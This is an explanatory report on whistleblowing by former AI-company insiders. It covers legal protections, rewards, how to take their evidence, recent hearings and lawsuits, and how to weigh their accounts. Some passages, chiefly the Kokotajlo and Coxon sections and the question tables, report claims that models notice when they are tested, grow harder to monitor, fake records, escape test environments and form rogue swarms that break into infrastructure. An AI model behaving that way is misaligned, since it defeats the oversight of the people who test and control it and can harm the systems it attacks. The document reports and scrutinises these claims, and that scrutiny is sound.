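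Equity gives a company power over former staff for much longer. Even if it leaves vested shares alone, a private company can usually decide who takes part in a share sale without giving a reason. Someone left out may not learn of it until former colleagues mention that they have sold. She would then have to show that her report influenced a decision the company was entitled to make for almost any other reason. The evidence would be in the minutes, emails and invitation list, all of which the company holds.

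A stock market listing will reduce this pressure, because former employees can usually sell their shares without anyone's permission once any initial ban on selling has expired. A listing also brings the company under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud against shareholders, but not those whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has stronger remedies for people who report securities violations, but only if they have reported them to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). An employee fired after complaining only internally would have no claim under that act.

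### Whether rewards would help

Rewards go further than protection from retaliation because they can leave a whistleblower better off, rather than just no worse off. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in a successful case if the sanctions exceed $1 million and the information was original. Former employees and people who report anonymously through a lawyer can qualify.

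There is reasonably good evidence that this works in finance. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers under the SEC's scheme with companies already exposed to them under similar state laws, and estimated that the scheme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent. This fits the healthcare figures in the 2010 study of corporate fraud. But these studies concern false accounts and false bills, which leave a paper trail and a sum of money to recover.

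People also report more when retaliation would harm them less. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when American states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less painful. An AI researcher's position is closer to that of these employees than to that of someone reporting accounting fraud, so the finding suggests that a fund to replace lost income might help even without large rewards.

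Copying the SEC's scheme for AI would be difficult because the fines are small. The maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30 per cent award would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. If a company has broken no law, there is no penalty to share, so rewarding people who report dangers that are legal would require public money and a way to judge each warning's value. Such rewards could also encourage people to exaggerate. The EU can impose much larger fines under the AI Act, but the Whistleblower Directive does not require governments to pay whistleblowers.

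### Leaks and poor performers

Employers object that broad protection would let people steal secrets and call it whistleblowing. The bills in Congress address most of this concern by limiting who may receive a report. S. 1792 would protect a researcher who told a qualified official about a dangerous model, but not one who told a newspaper or a rival. Wilson and colleagues add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets, and that a worker can often report a test's result without explaining how the test works. The limit on recipients is the better argument. The number of known cases is weak evidence because Wilson and colleagues campaign for these laws and companies may settle such cases quietly.

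It has a drawback, however, because the people best able to understand a technical warning may work for an evaluator and not for the government. A narrow rule could protect staff who answer questions from an evaluator their company has engaged, as long as they keep to the agreed subject. Protecting disclosures to any self-described safety group would go too far. The narrow rule would have made Korbak's position clearer without covering private chats with just anyone. The auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House accord would also be more useful under such a rule.

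The worry about poor performers is better founded. An employee who expects to lose her job could make a report first and then claim retaliation, and "clear and convincing" is a demanding standard for an employer with thin records. Some managers would probably keep a weak employee longer than they should. But the company can still dismiss her if it can justify doing so, and she still has to show that she reasonably believed what she reported. An employer that wrote down its concerns before the report is in a strong position. The Labor Department dismisses far more whistleblower complaints than it upholds, so the larger risk under existing federal laws is that good claims fail.

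Companies can also protect themselves by publishing clear rules on contact with outside researchers, giving reasons for dismissal in writing, and letting someone outside the management chain review a decision to dismiss a person who has raised a concern. OpenAI says its rules were clear, and the three researchers asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. A written rule with examples would have made this dispute much easier to judge.

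### Where a former insider can get help

Specialist groups have formed to address these gaps. AIWI, formerly OAISIS, supports AI insiders and publishes accounts of past cases. Its Third Opinion service lets workers ask independent experts a question without sharing confidential material, which helps those unsure whether what they saw is dangerous or normal. Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets people deposit information securely and looks for others who have reported something similar.

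That matching addresses a problem Wilson and colleagues found at Boeing, where several employees had each seen a safety hazard but did not know that others had too. A company can dismiss one complaint as a personal grudge much more easily than five. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project offer legal help in the United States, and the charity Protect runs an advice line in Britain. EU governments must make free advice on whistleblowers' rights available to the public.

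Many AI workers seem not to know any of this. One respondent to an OAISIS survey reported having "no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government, and believed that using them would have breached a confidentiality agreement. An official who hears from such a person can give them a list of lawyers without recommending one. The worker should speak to a lawyer before a support group, because a conversation with a lawyer about legal advice is normally privileged, while a company may be able to demand records of a conversation with a support group. They should also do so soon, since aviation workers have only 90 days to file a retaliation complaint and the deadlines under other laws vary.

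## Taking evidence in interviews, hearings and court

Once a former insider has her own lawyer, an investigator can start taking her evidence. The order of the steps matters because some early mistakes are irreversible. For example, a witness who has described a trade secret on television can no longer disclose it in confidence.

### First contact and the confidential interview

Lawyers can usually approach former staff without the company's consent, but they must not use the conversation to obtain information the company has a legal right to withhold. If a former employee has her own lawyer for the matter, they must contact her through that lawyer. If she doesn't, they must make clear whom they represent, because she may assume they are on her side.

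Some judges are stricter about people who know a lot about the other side's legal position. In *Camden v. Maryland* (1996), a federal judge disqualified a plaintiff's lawyers for dealing privately with a former university employee who had investigated that plaintiff's complaint for the university. A former employee who had worked on a developer's leak inquiry would raise the same problem.

An investigator should promise only as much confidentiality as they can deliver. A congressional committee can vote to publish what it has heard, and in a civil suit each side usually has to name the people whose evidence it may use. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that before the New York City Council's October 2026 hearing on AI, its speaker, Julie Menin, encouraged current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The invitation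 is good, but a cautious witness would first ask how the council stores names and whether a public records request could reveal them.

At least one person in the interview room should understand the technology. Otherwise, a lawyer might write down that a company "turned off monitoring" when the witness said that monitoring was never on by default for one kind of test run. The interviewer should ask how the witness knows each thing, who else saw it and which documents record it, then let her correct the notes. Lying to a federal investigator is a crime even without an oath, so she needs to feel free to say she does not know.

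### Securing documents

A good interview produces a list of documents, with their dates, authors and locations. The investigator can then order the company to preserve them and hand over copies. Speed matters if staff use disappearing messages. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, but messages automatically deleted before anyone asked for them may be impossible to recover.

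Letting the company collect the files also protects the investigator. In June 2026 a judge again dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). An evaluator or law firm that asks a witness to bring files loses that defence.

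Privileged documents can do even more damage. In *Richards v. Jain* (2001), a former executive of the internet company InfoSpace gave his lawyers a disk of emails he had kept. A paralegal read some privileged emails on it, and the judge disqualified the whole firm. The executive had to find new lawyers, although the emails may have helped his case.

### Voluntary or compelled, open or closed

A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, a formal order to testify or produce documents. Many agreements expressly allow legally required disclosures, though they often require the witness to notify the company first so that it can ask a court to narrow the order. Lawyers for a willing witness therefore sometimes ask for a subpoena. It protects her only on the subjects it covers, and she remains bound by the agreement when she talks to reporters.

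Appearing voluntarily is quicker than waiting for a subpoena and lets a former insider choose what to discuss. It suits someone who will give opinions or repeat public facts, but someone who will reveal confidential facts should normally wait for a subpoena. Some issuers, such as a city council, may struggle to enforce a subpoena in another state, so a company could argue that a witness there was not really compelled.

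Committees should hear trade secrets in closed session, because the federal immunity for telling officials about them applies only to disclosures made in confidence. A witness who describes a model's architecture at a televised hearing probably loses that immunity, even if she was subpoenaed. Senate rules let a committee close a hearing in some cases to protect trade secrets. The committee can take the sensitive evidence privately and then agree with the witness which subjects she will cover in public. However, the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, so she could not stop a member from repeating the secrets there.

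British witnesses have clearer protection in Parliament. Under Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689, courts cannot question what someone tells a parliamentary committee, and an 1892 Act makes it a crime to punish a witness for that evidence. In the EU, the Commission's powers under the AI Act are directed at the developer, so a former employee who helps the AI Office generally does so voluntarily.

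### Fact witnesses and expert witnesses

In a US federal court, a fact witness may testify only about matters she knows personally. Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets her give opinions that rest on what she perceived, help the court, and do not depend on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. For example, an engineer can say that her manager seemed annoyed when she reported an alert.

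A former insider who wants to testify that the company's monitoring would have missed most escapes must qualify as an expert under Rule 702 through her knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Her knowledge must help the judge or jury, and she must have enough facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has stated expressly that the side calling her must show the judge that she more likely than not meets all these requirements. Having worked at a frontier developer makes her qualified, but she still needs a reliable method.

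A former insider can testify both as a fact witness and as an expert, though lawyers often prefer to use different people for the two roles. A retained expert normally has to write a report disclosing her opinions, her reasons and her pay, and if she also testifies about facts, a jury may have trouble telling what she saw from what she concluded. Legislatures do not apply these rules, but their investigators can still draft separate questions about what a witness saw and what she concluded.

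| Subject | Question that invites a forecast or opinion | Question about facts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | How likely is a catastrophe? | Which safety tests did the last model fail, and who approved its release? |
| Monitoring | Could an agent escape unnoticed? | When did staff first see an agent outside its test environment, and whom did they tell? |
| Staffing | Does the company take safety seriously? | How many technical staff worked on safety in the month you left? |
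| Code review | Will AI soon write code that nobody understands? | Which AI-written changes could go live without a person reading them? |

### Payment, secrecy orders and threats

Federal law forbids paying anyone for testimony, whether in court, before a congressional committee or at an agency hearing. It allows travel costs, the reasonable value of time lost, and a reasonable fee for an expert's work. The official attendance fee in federal court is $40 a day. Payment should not depend on what the witness says or who wins, and any payment, including a statutory reward, will come up in cross-examination. One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay. Such a reward is lawful, but it gives the witness an interest she should disclose.

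A court can use a protective order to examine trade secrets without making them public. The order might let only the outside lawyers and approved experts read a document, or require them to inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection. A company can object to a particular expert, and the objection is reasonable if she now works for a competitor. These orders usually confine the material to one lawsuit, so a regulator that wants the same documents has to demand its own copies or persuade the judge to allow sharing.

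Using threats or corrupt persuasion to keep someone from testifying in federal court, to Congress or before a federal agency is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Interfering with a person's livelihood because she gave a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime is punishable by up to 10 years. A witness cannot make a prosecutor bring charges, but she can sue over some conspiracies to punish federal court witnesses. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), the Supreme Court held that losing a job can count as the injury in such a suit, even if the employer could have dismissed the worker at any time. These federal laws do not cover a city council hearing, where a witness would depend on state law.

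### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four former insiders, who all appeared voluntarily and in public. William Saunders had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Helen Toner had sat on its board and voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta.

Saunders gave the most useful evidence. He said that for long periods, OpenAI's security was so weak that he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had worked inside those systems, and the company would have records that could confirm or refute his claim. He also told senators that AI as capable as people might be only three years away, but this was an opinion about something he could not know.

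Toner's evidence was mostly about attitudes. She said that people inside the leading companies treated building human-level AI as a serious goal, while many outsiders thought such talk was marketing. As a former director, she could say this with some authority, and it may have changed how senators read the companies' statements. Her evidence gave investigators much less to check than Saunders's claim did.

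The hearing put these accounts on the record and helped the case for protecting AI whistleblowers. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, co-sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months later, though he had been criticising the companies for years. The subcommittee does not appear to have published any findings on the security weaknesses. It could have asked OpenAI when they arose, who could use them and when the company fixed them, though OpenAI had no witness on the panel to answer that day.

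### The New York City Council in October 2026

All 51 members of the council met on 5 October to question former insiders and companies in the same hearing and to consider ten bills, according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena.

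OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, while Meta had committed earlier. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists whom the four companies chose. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three sent policy staff, who are less likely to know what happened on a particular test run.

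Turner's evidence was the easiest to check. He said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. This gives an investigator a document, a recipient and a rough date. But Turner had already published the story in July, so the hearing obliged him to tell the truth but produced no new lead. Coxon's statement that staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully was less precise, though investigators could test it against code review records.

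Menin asked the companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario." According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". This seems harsh, because any figure would have been a guess.

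Dwyer then said that developers should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. That gave the council an opening for factual questions about whether OpenAI had written such a case for its newest model, who had approved it, and whether the company would give the council a copy. The city's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked which guardrail the companies would resist most, according to New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026). The witnesses could at least know the answer to that question, though a policy executive has good reason to answer it vaguely.

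SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Musk's SpaceX and the successor to xAI, responded to its subpoena, as Chen reports, but sent nobody to the first hearing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) reports that the company agreed to testify once it faced court enforcement. At the follow-up hearing on 16 October, the former xAI engineer Devin Kim told the council that only three of xAI's 200 technical staff had worked on safety training while he was there. Legislatures need this kind of evidence from former insiders because payroll and project records can confirm it.

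Kim also had an interest in the outcome. He had sued xAI in June, alleging that it dismissed him in September 2025 before a planned safety presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The council should have the lawsuit on record alongside his figure, although the lawsuit does not make the figure wrong.

Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages government affairs for SpaceXAI, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and the concerns he had raised (BKReader, *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*). His lawsuit had been public for four months by then. In federal civil cases, Rule 30(b)(6) addresses this problem by letting a party list the subjects it wants to cover and requiring the company to send someone prepared to give the company's information on them. A council could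 similarly list subjects in its subpoena, which would give it stronger grounds to complain if the witness was uninformed.

Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, said the companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and rogue AI, and promised follow-up letters (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026). The requests in those letters will probably matter more than anything in the first hearing, which lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

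This follow-up is technical work. Someone has to pick out each claim in the transcript that a record could confirm, then request that record by name with a deadline. For Kim's claim, that means asking for monthly headcounts and a definition of "safety training". Without the definition, the company could count anyone who had ever filtered a dataset. A council with no engineer on staff could borrow one from a university for a few weeks.

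### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a former insider who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company, claiming that Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had enriched themselves by abandoning its non-profit mission. He wanted $134 billion in damages and a return to a non-profit structure (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked to file a brief as friends of the court, meaning outsiders who offer a judge their views. They argued that removing the non-profit's control would betray OpenAI's mission, and described how the company had used that control to recruit and reassure staff. Such a brief is not testimony, because nobody cross-examines the people who sign it, but lawyers can use it to identify potential witnesses.

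OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its non-profit would stay in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The twelve former employees may have contributed to that decision, but unlike the attorneys general, they had no legal power over the restructuring.

The lawsuit was most useful to outsiders for the evidence taken before the trial. In a deposition, which is sworn questioning outside court, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors in 2023 that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He conceded that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. The deposition therefore established that the memo existed and what Sutskever had believed, but it was weaker evidence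 that every accusation in the memo was true.

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 with Musk as the first witness. He had firsthand knowledge of OpenAI's founding and had given it about $38 million, but he also owned a rival developer and was asking for a very large sum, which gave OpenAI's lawyers ample grounds to question his motives. Sutskever testified in person. The jury watched recorded depositions from Murati, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, about Altman's honesty and the board's decision to remove him.

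Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve who had signed the brief, testified about OpenAI's approach to safety. She said the company had moved from research towards products, and cited Microsoft's test in India, which Kokotajlo had made public in 2024. On cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI probably needed a lot of money to pursue its goal and that, in her speculative opinion, its approach to safety was better than xAI's. The comparison did little to weaken her account of OpenAI, but it was awkward for Elon Musk, who founded xAI and whose lawyers had called her.

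*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the suit in May because it found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury did not have to decide whether the former insiders were right about Altman or about safety, so nobody should cite the verdict as a finding on either. A lawyer planning a case around such witnesses should check the filing deadline before taking depositions.

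### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco industry

The best-documented precedent is the older case of Jeffrey Wigand, who was head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson until it dismissed him in 1993. Later that year the company sued him, alleging that he had discussed his severance terms, and it suspended benefits that his family depended on for medical care. He then signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

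In 1994 Wigand began secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration, which was investigating whether companies manipulated the nicotine in cigarettes. He stayed anonymous while he explained the chemistry and helped officials interpret what they had found elsewhere, including how ammonia compounds could increase nicotine's effect. This is probably the most useful model for an AI testing body, because much of what it needs from former staff is help in knowing what to ask for.

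Wigand lost that protection after he recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in August 1995. The programme had earlier paid him $12,000 to analyse another tobacco company's documents. CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing him to break his contract. His identity leaked in November. Brown & Williamson sued him within days and won a court order in Kentucky, where he lived, forbidding him to reveal its secrets. By then he was publicly known as a witness but had not yet given sworn evidence.

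Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and its lawyers took Jeffrey Wigand's deposition on 29 November 1995. He testified even though he risked jail for contempt when he returned to Kentucky. Over repeated objections from Brown & Williamson's lawyer, he made three specific allegations about the company. He said that its former chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine, that a company lawyer had cut damaging passages from the minutes of a research meeting, and that the company had kept using an additive after he warned that it was unsafe.

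The Wall Street Journal published parts of Wigand's deposition in January 1996, and CBS broadcast its full interview with him in February. Brown & Williamson's investigators had meanwhile compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on his private life. The Journal checked its accusations and found many of the serious ones unsupported. This helped Wigand a great deal, but it was luck, so an agency that plans to have a former insider testify in public should first go through her past with her lawyer and prepare answers to likely accusations.

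Internal company documents also supported Wigand's evidence, which made it much harder to dismiss him as a bitter former employee. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents from a law firm, and the University of California put many of them online in 1995. Some showed that the company's executives had privately called nicotine addictive decades earlier. Williams took the papers without permission, and the company fought him in court for years, so no lawyer should recommend his method.

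In 1998 the biggest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Wigand was one of several causes, along with the documents, other witnesses and the number of states that sued. Those states could also point to smokers who had already fallen ill, whereas a former AI researcher often describes a harm that has not happened yet.

Brown & Williamson agreed to drop its lawsuit against Wigand in 1997, as part of settlement talks with the states. The lawsuit had continued for about a year and a half after he testified, and his marriage had ended. An agency that asks someone to take a similar risk should first find out who will pay that person's lawyer for that long.

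## Judging how far to trust a former insider's account

Jeffrey Wigand's testimony was hard to dismiss because the tobacco company's own documents supported it. Most former AI insiders have no comparable documents to support their accounts when they first speak, so officials must decide which parts to act on before anyone has confirmed them. A former employee who worked on a training run last spring may be the best available source on that run, but no better than a well-read outsider at predicting what AI will do in 2030.

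### Splitting the account

Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off an alarm in March and that her manager said the security staff had agreed to it. She also says that the company cared more about its launch date than about safety, and that a model will eventually escape.

Suppose a former employee says she saw her team switch off an alarm. A system log could confirm that. If she knows what the security staff did only from her manager, her statement is good evidence of what he said but weak evidence of what they did. If she says the team switched off the alarm to meet a launch date, she is inferring a motive, and other explanations might fit the same facts. The alarm may have been faulty, for instance. If she also makes a prediction that nobody can check yet, its value depends on her reasons and on how her earlier predictions turned out.

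When people talk, they seldom separate what they saw firsthand from what others told them or what they concluded later. "We knew the tests were useless" can mean that the speaker ran the tests, heard a colleague complain about them, or came to that view a year after leaving.

An investigator can then check each statement against the insider's role and interests, the dates, any documents and other witnesses. Her job should have let her see what she describes, and the dates should fit what is already known about the model in question. The best documents are those written at the time, especially messages she sent before she had any quarrel with the company.

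Corroboration has to concern the allegation itself. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court still ruled the search unlawful, because anyone could have seen the shirt, and describing it correctly did not show that the caller knew about the gun. Similarly, a former employee who correctly describes a company's office layout and team names has shown only that she worked there, not that her allegations are true.

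A former insider's interests are best considered last, because they can bias the assessment of everything else. They are a reason to check a statement more carefully, but seldom a reason to reject it. NATO forces and many police services grade a source's reliability, from A to F, separately from each piece of information, from 1 to 6. An official can then record that an honest person has said something doubtful, or that a person with an obvious grudge has handed over a genuine email.

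### Jacob Coxon's posts

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), the first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for the safety researcher Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

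The posts contain very little that Coxon saw himself. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is his judgement about the decision to race at all, not a report of misconduct. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His clearest observation, also from that interview, is one that transcripts could confirm. He said that models know when people are testing them and think about it, and that this was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

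Coxon's most striking claim concerned what others had told him. In a post reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". He gave no names or dates. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) also quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is an inference about what several thousand people think. The statement that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" is a prediction.

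A pretraining researcher would know about training plans and schedule pressure, but less about how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

Accounts differ on how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, which fits the company's six-month vesting rule. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, and some critics say six weeks. An offer letter would settle the matter. In a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised anyone could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". This is a fair criticism of what Coxon says about Anthropic in particular, but he had spent most of the three years before joining Anthropic at OpenAI.

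### The colleagues who agreed

Companies mostly responded to earlier resignations of this kind with silence. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

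These replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about private fear, because each person knows his own beliefs firsthand. They don't confirm that either company had behaved irresponsibly. Amodei also disagreed with Coxon about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei had published an essay the day before saying that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, according to paddo.

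Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is probably the most useful sentence in the episode. It concerns his own area of responsibility, it is awkward for his employer, and an investigator could test it by asking for whatever plans exist. His 10 per cent is only a personal estimate, though other researchers have given similar ones. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts found a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control. A common estimate can still be wrong, and in a forecasting tournament held the same year, specialists in AI risk gave a median of only 3 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. Forecasters chosen for their accuracy on other subjects gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

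Many people took Hubinger's post for a public relations blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The marketing theory is hard to disprove, but telling future shareholders that nobody knows how to control the product would be an unlikely way to attract them.

### Coxon's motives and connections

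The fullest attack on Coxon's motives came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and opposes the movement to slow it down. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) points out that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of "political technology", in 2021. Coxon reportedly received $20,159 the following year from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of the effective altruist donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is unconfirmed and that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. He notes that Coxon told TIME he hopes to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit.

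If this is right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he worked at a frontier developer, and it would be misleading to present him as an engineer whose job changed his mind. His inferences therefore deserve less weight, since he may have interpreted what he saw in light of what he already believed. But his earlier views have no bearing on whether models can detect when people are testing them. The money is a weaker reason to doubt him, because the scholarship came years before he resigned, and Goertzel himself says the donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so Moskovitz stood to lose from an attack on the company.

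Other critics concentrated on the publicity. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, also sees what appears to be a coordinated effort, though as a long-standing critic of the movement. The Wall Street Journal did publish an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts specialising in AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo answers that this is an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message would arrange.

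Coordination seems to help explain the size of the audience, but it is little evidence of whether the posts are true. It would matter if the colleagues who agreed had been part of the plan, because their agreement would then be less spontaneous than it looked. An investigator could ask Hubinger and Marks when they first heard that the posts were coming.

### The effect in the Senate

Two days after the resignation, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, the resignation had largely motivated the bill and the senators might introduce it the following week. A Democrat and two Republicans, one of them the majority leader, do not often work together on AI, so the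 report deserves some weight.

But the sources were anonymous, and people promoting a bill have a reason to connect it to the week's biggest story. Other AI safety efforts were also under way. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass safety legislation. Senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and had sent OpenAI 16 questions. Bernie Sanders was already preparing a bill to pause AI development. Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders considered the matter pressing, and the House had only four more days in session before the election.

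Coxon probably sped up work that the summer's attacks had prompted. His posts gave senators almost no facts they could have verified in two days, so they were presumably responding to the size of his audience and the agreement of colleagues. A committee that wanted to act on his account would still have had to find the facts itself.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

Kokotajlo spoke for five minutes to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September 2026, more than two years after he left OpenAI. His spoken statement contained 45 sentences, excluding courtesies and signposts. The table sorts them, counting quoted sentences separately. Another reader might reasonably sort a few of them differently.

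| Kind of statement | Sentences | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand | 3 | His forecasting job at OpenAI, his reasons for leaving, his present work |
| Learned from others | 19 | AI writes almost all the code at leading companies; they have begun to automate research; about half their computing power goes to AI research; models notice tests, are getting harder to monitor and have faked records; there were several rogue swarms; METR had six days |
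| Inference or judgement | 6 | The companies are racing; alignment is an immature science; the industry is prone to mistake a patch for a solution; nobody has meaningfully slowed down |
| Forecast | 14 | A 50 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028; swarms hundreds of times larger; tests that soon reveal almost nothing; misbehaviour that people notice too late |
| Recommendation | 3 | More transparency; less computing power for automating research; government intervention |

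All three first-hand sentences are about Kokotajlo himself. This is not a criticism of him, since he appeared as an analyst of the industry and marked some of his second-hand knowledge with words such as "apparently".

The 19 sentences that report what he learned from others are good leads, and several are easy to check. He said that the swarm behind the Hugging Face attack had about a thousand agents. By METR's count, that is roughly right for all the agents on the message board but too high for those that joined the attack. He was right that METR spent six days on the premises, but did not mention that OpenAI had extended the visit. He also said that there were several swarms. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) likewise describes group after group of agents forming over the summer, but Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien are campaigners who did not see the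 systems either. OpenAI's admission that agents had broken into its own infrastructure is better support, because the company had no wish to exaggerate.

The best inside evidence in Kokotajlo's statement came from Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo quoted Selsam as writing that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage properly with the models' explanations. Selsam was describing his own working day. The subcommittee could have invited him, or asked OpenAI how many of its researchers work the same way.

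### His record as a forecaster

Fourteen of the 45 sentences depend on Kokotajlo's judgement about the future, and his past forecasts are a better guide to how far to trust those than his former job is. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. He foresaw the hype and investment around very large language models, and their use in larger systems that work through tasks in steps. He expected an AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta built one in 2022 that beat most human players. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories by about now, which has not happened in the form he described.

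*AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025, depicted AI research becoming fully automated during 2027. By that November he said that progress had been somewhat slower and that his best guess for human-level AI was "around 2030". His team later calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In the Senate he gave even odds of automated research by the end of 2028. That is a different milestone from human-level AI, so the two dates aren't directly comparable, but he seems to have moved his estimate later and then earlier again as evidence came in.

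He told senators that the period in which people could follow a model's reasoning by reading it was ending, "as I predicted it would". In the scenario, a company switches to less readable reasoning in March 2027. Reports about OpenAI's Astra models in September 2026 suggest that the change began sooner.

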